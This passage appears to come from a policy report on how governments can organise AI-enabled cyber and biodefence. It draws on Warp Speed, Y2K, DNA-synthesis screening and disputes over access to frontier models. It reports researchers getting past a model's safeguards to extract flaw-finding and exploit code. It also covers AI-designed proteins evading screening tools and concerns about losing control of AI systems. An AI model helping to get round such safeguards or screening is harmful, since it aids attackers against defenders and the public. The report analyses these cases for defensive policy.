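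AI companies could use a similar consortium to share the cost of checking reports of flaws or building test networks. If it worked, their total spending on defence might fall, so a government should judge it by how many machines become safer rather than by how much the companies spend. Some small chipmakers complained that SEMATECH's fees and priorities suited its largest members. Small utilities could not afford to join an AI consortium, so the government should also make sure that they benefit from its work.

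### A Warp Speed for cyberdefence

Ee and Kraprayoon want the American government to lead an Operation Warp Speed for cyberdefence. They compare restrictions on powerful models such as Mythos to a pandemic lockdown, which slows the danger but doesn't end it. AI tools that ordinary defenders can use would be the equivalent of a vaccine. They cite China as a warning. Its lockdowns held Covid-19 back for two years, but its vaccines were less potent and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

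The government would lead every step of using capable models to protect utilities, from choosing whom to help first to installing the tools. When choosing, it would consider both how much damage the loss of each service would do and how long the service would take to recover. A well-protected power grid might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Grants would pay for some of the tools, as in the UPGRADE programme for hospitals. The government would also promise to buy tools for its own networks if the tools met set performance standards. Banks, insurers and pension funds could contribute, since they would lose heavily from a large attack.

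The case for public action to protect water utilities is strong because security companies have little reason to build products for a small, scattered group of customers with tight budgets. The basic technology also exists, which is one of Robertson and Wu's two conditions for copying Warp Speed. The other is an urgent and specific goal that most of the people involved agree on. They consider curing cancer too broad a goal because there are so many kinds of cancer. "Securing critical infrastructure" is also too broad. Repairing every serious known flaw in the control systems of the 500 largest water utilities within a year would be much closer to Warp Speed's goal.

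Warp Speed did well on the first three parts of the four-part test for past programmes, with a clear target, a good measure and a committed buyer. It did less well on the last because it did not face an opponent that deliberately adapted, although the virus did change and later variants weakened the vaccines' protection against infection. Attackers study defences, including the protective tools themselves, to find ways round them. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, a category that includes security products.

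The plan addresses this only partly. It relies on operators' reports to keep improving the tools, and it aims to prepare defenders for later jumps in AI's abilities. That is sensible, but it would require a permanent service. HHS and the Pentagon could wind down Warp Speed's vaccine development once they had enough doses, while a cyberdefence programme would need a budget for as long as attackers kept adapting.

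Another difficulty is the variety of systems to protect. The same vaccine works in nearly everyone, but a tool that repairs one utility's pump controls may break another's. Starting with widely shared software, as Ee and Kraprayoon suggest, is the best way to make the task manageable, though it won't help with old equipment that only a few utilities use.

A national service programme could supply those utilities with the on-site engineers that Ee and Kraprayoon propose. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Placing an engineer at each for one month would take nearly 4,200 years of labour and cost about $830 million, at $200,000 a year per engineer. That is about 4% of Warp Speed's $20 billion, but recruiting 4,200 suitable engineers would be much harder than raising the money. Shared regional teams would need fewer people and could stay to maintain what they installed.

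The FDA could compare how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fell ill, but cyberdefence has no agreed equivalent. Ee and Kraprayoon would test tools on digital twins, but they do not specify a performance threshold. The threshold could combine the share of serious flaws a tool repairs, how long each repair takes and how many breakdowns the tool causes. Independent testers would have to add new attacks every year, or developers would learn to pass the old ones. The government should settle these rules before it signs large orders, because VaxGen's contract shows what can happen when requirements are still changing.

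Even with a good test, the plan to buy tools for government networks would leave out hospitals and utilities, which mostly buy their own software. Washington, by contrast, bought Covid-19 vaccines for the whole country and gave them away. A tool that suits a large federal agency may be useless to a rural water company. Purchasing standards could still influence what suppliers offer other customers, but a direct commitment would help more. For example, the government could promise $20,000 a year for each of 1,000 small utilities, paid to whichever supplier protects it, as long as the supplier's tool passes that year's test. This would cost at most $100 million over five years. Suppliers would have a reason to keep their tools working, and the government would not pay for unused licences.

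Warp Speed's decision to build factories before it had a vaccine would also be worth copying. The scarce resource in cyberdefence is engineers who can install and check repairs. The government could hire and train them now, while developers are still testing the tools. If a different tool from the one officials expected proved best, the engineers would still know the utilities' systems, so much less money would be wasted than on a factory built for a failed vaccine.

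## When the state sets conditions but does not build

A government that sends engineers to water utilities has to pay the engineers and decide which utilities get help first. A government can instead leave both jobs to private firms and change what a firm gains or loses by ignoring a weakness. This costs taxpayers much less and can affect a whole industry at once, but it works only if its firms can afford to respond.

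### How rules change a firm's decision

Suppose a company sells pump-control software to water utilities, and fixing a weakness in the software would cost $2 million. If the company does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that costs utilities and their customers $50 million and the company $5 million in lost sales. The company's expected loss is $0.5 million, so it does not fix the weakness, although the expected harm to others is $5 million.

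Liability makes the company pay for some of that harm. If a court would make it pay half, its expected loss rises to $3 million and the repair becomes worthwhile. But a company worth only $10 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 million and it still doesn't make the repair. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full claim would charge much more to cover unrepaired software.

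The state can also give companies legal protection for sharing information. A company that finds a flaw in a component its rivals also use gains little by warning them, and it could be sued if the warning is mistaken. Protection removes that reason to keep quiet, though it doesn't give the company a new reason to make repairs. Outside researchers need similar protection when they test a company's software, because prosecutors might otherwise treat the test as a break-in.

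A disclosure duty works through customers' buying decisions. If the company had to tell utilities about the weakness and expected to lose another $2 million in profit as a result, it would make the repair. Disclosure helps buyers who cannot judge security for themselves, provided they understand the warning and can buy from another supplier.

Governments are also large customers. If only repaired software qualifies for a public contract worth $3 million in profit, the company will make the repair, and private utilities will probably get it too because maintaining two versions is expensive. Governments can also set conditions on purchases they fund but don't make themselves. For example, they could let utilities spend public grants only on software that meets a government standard.

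| Instrument | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive: software makers must compensate people harmed by defects, without proof of fault | Applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Protection for testing | US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers | Policy since 2022, not a law |
| Disclosure | EU Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report flaws that attackers are using | Reporting duty from September 2026, main security rules from December 2027 |
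| Disclosure | FRONTIER Act: AI developers would report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | US bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| Purchasing standard | UK Cyber Essentials: bidders for some government contracts need a basic security certificate | In use since 2014 |
| Funding condition | US policy on synthetic DNA: federally funded researchers must use approved suppliers | Issued on 5 November 2026, phased in over 340 days |

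The European liability rules cover injuries and private losses, so a hospital could not use them to recover its own business losses. They exempt free software developed outside a business, which is sensible because a volunteer maintainer could not afford damages or insurance. The United States is still debating liability. Newsroom America lists recommendations on cyberattack liability from a White House AI task force in November 2026, but these do not change what a company owes.

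Badly drafted liability rules can also favour some developers over others. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a developer loses control of an open-weight model once people download it. A rule that makes developers answer for every later use is therefore much harder on open-weight developers than on companies that keep their models on their own servers. De Gregorio suggests a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they test their models properly and publish the results. That would work only if the required tests were demanding, since a company could otherwise gain protection just by completing paperwork.

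### The year-2000 repair

Governments relied heavily on private firms to prepare the world's computers for the year 2000. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 00 as 1900. Nobody knew how many systems would fail, but a shop's card reader might reject a valid card, or a bank might charge a century of interest.

Thomas (2017), who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K service, describes the work in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. Companies first had to list all their software and equipment, and many had no reliable list. They then searched the code for dates or set the clock forward to see what broke. Expanding every year to four digits was the most reliable repair, but it meant changing stored data and every connected system. A cheaper method, called windowing, made a program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99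 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem until dates passed the end of the window.

Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Many companies underestimated the job. The committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, shows AT&T's cost estimate rising from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Competition to sell repair tools made the work more efficient. Thomas reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but that automated tools eventually cut this to a few pennies.

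Companies had a strong reason to pay, because a failure would stop their own business. Other private firms added pressure. By 1997, most auditors had warned clients that they could not approve their accounts without evidence that essential systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks whose equipment could not handle cards expiring in 2000. Banks checked whether telephone companies were ready, and telephone companies checked the power companies.

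The federal government let most firms choose their own repairs. The Senate committee considered top-down regulation impractical outside already closely regulated industries, such as finance. There was too little time, and information about who was ready went out of date as soon as it was published. Instead, President Clinton created a council under John Koskinen in February 1998. It set up more than 20 working groups in which federal agencies and trade associations shared methods and tracked progress. The Senate committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters, which helped get chief executives to take up a problem that had been left to technicians. The securities regulator reminded listed companies that ordinary anti-fraud rules applied to what they told investors about their readiness.

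### A law to protect warnings

Companies were reluctant to share what they knew because they feared lawsuits if it proved wrong. Congress responded in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998).

If a company labeled a written statement a year-2000 readiness disclosure, an opponent in most private lawsuits could not use it as evidence that its contents were true. For example, a customer could not prove that a product had failed a test just by citing the supplier's admission. Someone who sued over a false statement also had to prove, to a high standard, that the statement was material and that the company had known it was false, intended to deceive or acted recklessly.

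The Act also let officials collect information in confidence. They could not share a company's answers without its consent, and nobody could use those answers in a civil lawsuit, although regulators could still obtain the same facts by other legal means. Until July 2001, rivals could cooperate on repairs without breaking competition law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.

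Companies remained responsible for the failures themselves, regulators could still bring cases, and most contract rights were unchanged. This was a good compromise because a company could be open about a problem without being excused from fixing it. A second law, in 1999, went further by discouraging lawsuits over the failures.

Gold Eagle, the American clearing house for software flaws, needs similar protection, but it should copy the confidential part of the Act, because a public list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to criminals. A public warning that a payroll system would fail on 1 January gave them little help. Companies also need to know that the protection will last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that share data about attacks, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before temporarily reviving it.

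### Whether the repair was needed

The new year brought hundreds of reported faults but no major disruption. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen took this as proof that the work had succeeded, and the Senate committee judged the spending necessary. The economist John Quiggin, who had been sceptical beforehand, thought most of the money had been wasted.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites countries and businesses that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country concentrated on its critical systems, yet it fared well. So did many small American businesses that had not prepared. Analysts had expected about a third of failures to occur during 1999, partly because many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin concludes that firms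 should have repaired a few essential systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

Thomas replies that late starters benefited from other people's work, because suppliers had already corrected many products and repair tools had become cheap. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* likewise argues that software patches issued worldwide protected people who had done nothing. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. One estimate Thomas cites puts its 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, about half the American figure of $195.

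Some of the faults were serious. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, they shut down the reactor. A British laboratory system that nobody had corrected began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

The evidence supports repairing essential systems in advance, but it probably does not justify everything that firms spent. Forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only about three had a problem. Kraft could not have known which ones without testing, and a failure could have stopped a production line, so the search may have been worthwhile. A small office could more easily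 have waited and corrected a wrong date by hand.

Quiggin explains the overspending by noting that managers faced little criticism for spending too much, but could expect a lawsuit if they waited and something went wrong. Liability, which corrects the neglect in the pump-software example, can therefore also lead firms to buy protection they do not need. This is most likely when nobody can measure the risk, as is often the case with new AI capabilities.

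Whether the Y2K spending was worthwhile remains unsettled because hardly anyone studied it properly. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* notes that the Senate committee's final report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. A government that requires companies to buy protection should plan the evaluation before the rules take effect, while it can still compare firms that have complied with similar firms that haven't.

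The year-2000 problem was also much easier than most AI defence. Everyone knew the deadline, and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. No adversary searched for systems they had missed or created new forms of the problem. The repair effort is good evidence that firms with money and a clear problem will act quickly if they can share information, but we can infer little from it about whether the same approach would protect a poor water utility from attackers who adapt.

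### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily, even though they face people who may try to deceive them and most of the benefit of screening goes to the public. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common code. Members screen each order, check who the customer is, and have an expert review any suspicious match. They refuse orders they cannot justify and keep records in case investigators need them. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes.

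Companies joined because a disaster traced to one of them could have ruined the whole industry, and because they hoped to show that they could regulate themselves. But suppliers that did not screen still had lower costs under the code, and membership did not guarantee that screening worked. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with the FBI's approval and made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them disguised fragments of a dangerous virus.

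This helps explain why parts of the industry now want a law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists industry support and bipartisan backing on national security grounds among the reasons that screening has political momentum in the United States. A supplier that already screens loses nothing if its rivals have to do the same. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. For example, a large supplier might favour a standard that only its own software could meet.

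The US government began with a condition on funding. In April 2024, the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 18 months after the order.

The new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

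The policy works because suppliers that do not screen would lose federally funded customers. Suppose a supplier has sales of $20 million a year, makes 25 cents of profit on each dollar, and would have to spend $1 million a year on screening. If federally funded laboratories account for 30 per cent of its sales, losing them would cost $1.5 million a year in profit, so it screens. If they account for only 10 per cent, losing them would cost $500,000, so it gives them up instead. A funding condition is therefore weakest against suppliers that mainly serve private or foreign customers.

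Kevin Esvelt of MIT also criticizes the policy in 王's article because it covers only researchers with federal money. He hopes it will lead companies to screen everyone, but worries that a buyer could split an order among suppliers so that none saw the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but they do not have to.

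Enforcement falls to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has a lot to do in a short time, and Endy doubts that it will get the money. Underfunded enforcement is a common weakness of rules that appear to cost the government nothing. If NIST cannot inspect suppliers, approval, too, could rest on unverified promises.

Congress could extend the duty to all American suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the necessary text already exists. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, had urged Congress to pass such a measure as an amendment to a biotechnology bill. A general duty would be fairer to careful suppliers and close the largest gap in the November policy. Other countries are moving in the same direction.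 Britain has published voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep their American customers.

Complete screening coverage is still a long way off. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened, someone who tried three suppliers at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one that did not. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Public disclosure helps utilities choose safer software, but here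 it could show attackers which suppliers are weakest. Inspectors should report failures to the regulator and the supplier, and publish only totals.

### Repairing a weakness that AI exposed

Screening for known dangers can miss new designs, and AI software can now change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. In 2023, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft began testing whether proteins redesigned this way would get past DNA suppliers' screening tools.

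In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers worked with DNA suppliers, screening companies and biosecurity specialists to test four screening tools. They used freely available AI software to design about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and the tools did not detect the variants reliably. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they could only estimate which ones would still work.

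They then followed software security's practice of coordinated disclosure, privately warning the toolmakers and government officials. The toolmakers developed fixes before the study was published. With these fixes, the tools caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function. The researchers also withheld the most sensitive data and arranged for an independent biosecurity organisation to decide who could see it.

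A follow-up tested the repaired tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two of the four tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, without further changes, and that upgraded versions of the other two also did better. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent because AI design will keep improving. One possible method is a watermark, a hidden signal that AI software adds to the proteins it designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that adds a watermark without damaging the protein's function. Watermarks could help suppliers trace designs from cooperative developers, but not designs made with software that doesn't add them.

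No government had to order these repairs, because the toolmakers had customers and reputations to protect and Microsoft was willing to pay for research with little direct return. But the project could improve only the tools of companies that took part, and it could not make a careless supplier install them. Private cooperation improves the tools and a legal duty requires suppliers to screen, so each would be less useful without the other.

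### The case for restraint

The history of screening supports the argument that private firms move faster. While officials were still replacing their framework, companies finished fixing a weakness it did not cover. A detailed rule requiring the old screening method might have slowed them down. A better rule would specify what a tool must detect and leave the method open, as long as the regulator updates the test. IAPS proposes that governments provide standard data and methods for testing what AI systems can do in cyberattack and defence, which would let them set such rules for software too.

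A state that leaves the choice of screening tool to suppliers also preserves variety. The four tools differed in how well they performed on short sequences. If a government had required every supplier to use one of the weaker two, every supplier would have had the same gap.

Rules can also strengthen the largest firms. A big AI company can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars of sales, while the same cost may force a small developer out of the market. Fist and colleagues would judge any new AI policy partly by whether it risks concentrating power in a few companies. They also prefer measures that are cheap, or that are useful even if the feared danger never arrives. DNA screening clearly fits this preference, because it guards against attackers whether or not they use AI.

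Governments that do not choose projects also avoid spending public money on the wrong ones. Private firms can still waste their own money, and they probably wasted billions preparing for the year 2000 under the threat of lawsuits. But their thousands of separate decisions at least produced different repair methods, and firms could copy the cheap ones. A government following a single plan based on the early forecasts of chip failures might have spent even more on chips that worked.

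The case for only setting conditions is much weaker when defenders lack money. A security standard doesn't give a rural hospital the funds to meet it, and a liability rule may bankrupt a small utility without making anyone safer. Here the government has to provide money or staff as well as set conditions.

### Whether defence can work everywhere

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that relying on a light-touch state and better defences would be reckless. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the capacity to halt the most advanced AI development.

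Barnett and Scher expect that under light regulation, powerful AI would reach many people, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation do not deter someone willing to die, so society would have to block attacks directly in every field where AI could help cause a catastrophe. They doubt that society can do this, and their main example is biological weapons, which appear much easier to use than to defend against.

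One weak field can greatly reduce the chance that defence holds in every field. Suppose there are five fields, and defence has a 90 per cent chance of holding in four of them but only 50 per cent in biology. If the chances are independent, the probability that it holds in all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 33 per cent. Perfect defence in the other four fields, including software, would raise that only to 50 per cent.

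Barnett and Scher also worry that developers will lose control of their own AI systems. Defences might limit the damage, but developers would still be unable to control those systems. Barnett and Scher expect light regulation to be unstable, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to national security. The US government has since restricted the release of some models.

Defence can be worth building even if it can't be the whole plan. If better screening and detection raised the chance that defence holds in biology from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance that it holds in all five fields would rise from 33 to 46 per cent. That is still far too low to rely on, but the gain is large and the measures cost little compared with a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher accept part of this argument, granting that faster defence may avoid some risks and that monitoring DNA synthesis could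 reduce some biological dangers at small cost.

Fist and colleagues add that stronger defences could let AI progress further before governments needed to slow it down. They agree that biology favours the attacker. Attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories, equipment and other physical things that take time to build. They conclude that governments should start early and pay for much of the work themselves, including $80 million a year for a pathogen early-warning system and reserves of protective masks.

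This reply answers the objection better for misuse than for loss of control, which DNA screening and software patches do little to prevent. It also involves conceding that a light-touch state is not enough in biology. Governments can rely mainly on setting conditions where firms can build the defence and have customers for it, as with much commercial software. In biology, governments should require every DNA supplier to screen orders, and should themselves pay for the detection and protective equipment that no customer will buy.

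## How far each model depends on the owners of the strongest AI

A government can pay for a hospital's AI defence without controlling the model that the defence uses. The company that owns the model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. The government can refuse to buy from the company or stop it from releasing a model, and in 2026 the American government did both to Anthropic. The hospital can do none of these things, and it can lose its protection when the company and the government disagree.

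### What each side could do without the other

The terms of a deal depend on what each side would do without one. Suppose a government runs a service that protects hospitals. With the strongest model, the service is worth $100 million a year. With the next best model, which costs $10 million, it is worth $60 million, or $50 million after paying for the model. The government will therefore pay up to $50 million for the strongest model, since a higher price would leave it with less than the $50 million it could get from the next best. If supplying the strongest model costs the developer $10 million, any price between $10 million and $50 million suits both sides, and splitting the gain equally gives a price of $30 million.

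Now suppose the next best model improves, so that the service would be worth $90 million if it used that model. The most the government will pay for the strongest model then falls to $20 million, and the equal-split price falls to $15 million. A good second supplier can therefore save the government a lot of money even if the government never buys from it.

The developer's bargaining position can improve over time. After a few years, the hospitals' tools and staff may depend so heavily on one model that switching would cost $25 million. If the government's alternative were otherwise unchanged, it would then pay up to $75 million, and the equal split would be $42.50 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The government should settle the terms of renewal before it builds the service around one model. A developer can also use its bargaining power to ask for more than money, such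 as a say in which hospitals get help first.

The government can threaten the developer with losses much larger than the value of the contract. If the developer earns $5 billion a year from the model, a 19-day ban costs it about $260 million, more than five times the highest price in the original example. But a ban also takes the model away from the hospitals, so the government can't carry out this threat without harming the people it wants to protect.

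### The Pentagon excludes a supplier

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the terms, but Amodei refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

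Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in California called one version of the designation unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, which rested on a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the contract allowed. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since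 2018.

The majority's fear is reasonable about AI suppliers in general. A company that can change a model after selling it has more control over its customer than a company that sells trucks. But a government can deal with that by buying elsewhere or insisting on a fixed version. A supply-chain label goes further because it also bars contractors from using the product in Pentagon work. It may also lead other companies to conclude that refusing a contract term is dangerous.

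The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but it also affected a supplier of defensive tools. The government was also inconsistent. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the designation. Anthropic had not given Mythos to CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect hospitals and utilities, so the strongest model went to the agency with the most expertise rather than the one closest to under-resourced defenders.

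### Nineteen days without two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

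The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

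Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 security specialists took a similar view. In an open letter described by SC Media, they argued that the technique only let people review code for flaws, which other models could also do. If so, the order deprived defenders of a tool but did little to hinder attackers. The government had a reason to act early, since it could not undo an attack that a newly released model had made possible. But it could have asked its own testers to compare the other models before shutting this one down, or exempted defenders it had already vetted.

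The effect on defenders was uneven. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost the new model, though they may have kept access to earlier versions. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco still had Mythos Preview, the version that Glasswing began with. Because these organisations kept a strong model, losing the improved one probably did only modest damage to their work.

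Foreign defenders had fewer alternatives. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating secure access to Mythos before the order, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The British government asked Washington for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Europeans now had to negotiate with the American government as well as with Anthropic.

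*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first effective use of a "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis replies that it was not a deliberate attempt to switch off Europe or any other ally. He is probably right, since Americans lost access to the models too. But whatever the motive, a European water company that relied on one of the models would still have lost access to it.

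On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests about ordinary code more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

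Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. It agreed to report serious ways around its safeguards and to take part in the government's clearing house for software flaws. Most of these promises are useful to the public, but the government obtained them from one company during a dispute, and they do not bind its rivals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Such a law would be better for defenders too, especially if it required the government to consider what they would lose when a release is blocked.

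### A discovery the companies made first

A company can also have an advantage by knowing something the government does not. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found these separately while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

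The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one program will not remove them. Users have to move to newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

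This was responsible behaviour, and it gave defenders time they would not have had if a criminal had made the discovery. But the government still depended on the companies' willingness to look for such weaknesses and report them. The companies say they reported promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check how long they waited. The companies also know which systems to replace first, while a hospital has to wait for advice from its suppliers or the government.

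Telling a government first is also risky because an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it, as Ross Anderson's example of a flaw in Windows showed. In this case the NSA publicly urged a faster change of standards on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the companies coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

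Because two companies found weaknesses separately, neither could have kept the government uninformed by staying silent. But their separate discoveries also suggest that a third developer, perhaps in another country, could find similar weaknesses. The best way for a government to avoid depending on what companies choose to report is to have its own team run such searches, although the team would need a model about as good as the companies' models.

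### Dependence under the three models

Private initiative leaves defenders most exposed. A developer can change the terms of its access programme, and most members have no contract with the government that would give them a say if it intervenes. The Glasswing partners who lost access to Mythos 5 in June had done nothing wrong and had no part in the dispute.

In a public-private partnership, only the terms of the contract protect the government. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions and later wanted to remove them. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab could have the opposite problem. If its scientists build their methods around the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, the companies will be in a strong bargaining position when the credits run out. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided much of this problem because three companies supplied models and the finalists had to release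 their own systems as open source. Anyone running those systems now can try a different model.

Limited state involvement depends least on any particular developer. A rule that DNA suppliers must detect dangerous sequences does not specify an AI model, and the screening tools do not need the strongest one, so suppliers can switch if a developer leaves the market. But the state depends heavily on companies for information, because it cannot write a sensible rule about an AI ability it does not know about.

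How much defenders depend on the strongest AI varies with the task as much as with whether development is public, private or a partnership. Anthropic's customers repaired their own software quickly with an AI model weaker than Mythos, and Trail of Bits did well in DARPA's final with mid-priced ones. A slightly older AI model is enough for much everyday defence. The strongest one matters most when a defender has to find a weakness before anyone else does.

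### Ways to reduce the dependence

The simplest protection is to use several suppliers. In June this would have worked well for any defender who could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to one of Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. However, engineers have to test every tool with at least two models and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. If that takes two engineers at $200,000 each, it adds $400,000 a year, which is too much for a rural hospital, though a national service can afford it.

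Having two suppliers gives less protection if the same event can remove both. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order that would cover both, the chance of losing both is more than 5 per cent. A European defender with two American suppliers is in roughly this position, and would gain more protection if its second supplier were outside the United States.

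Developers can promise continued access by contract. A hospital service could ask for six months' notice before a developer withdraws a model, a fixed price at renewal and the right to keep using an old version. The developer would charge for this, because keeping an old model running takes computers it could use for other work. An old version also becomes less useful as attackers improve. Such a contract would not have helped against the June order, which took effect immediately and overrode any promise Anthropic had made. Governments could address this by writing a transition period for approved defenders into their rules.

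Open-weight models offer much stronger protection against withdrawal because nobody can take back a copy a defender has downloaded. Hugging Face relied on one to investigate its July break-in. But users must provide their own computers and staff, and attackers can download the same model. Open-weight models also trail the leading models. With a lag of eight months and cyber capabilities doubling every four months, they have about a quarter of the leader's capability. That may be enough to sort alerts but not to find a new flaw first.

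Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a Western government may worry about hidden behaviour that its testers have missed. The supply of open-weight models could also stop, because a developer that publishes one model has no duty to publish the next. Governments could pay a domestic developer to release a model for defensive work, but they would have to judge whether the release would help attackers more than defenders.

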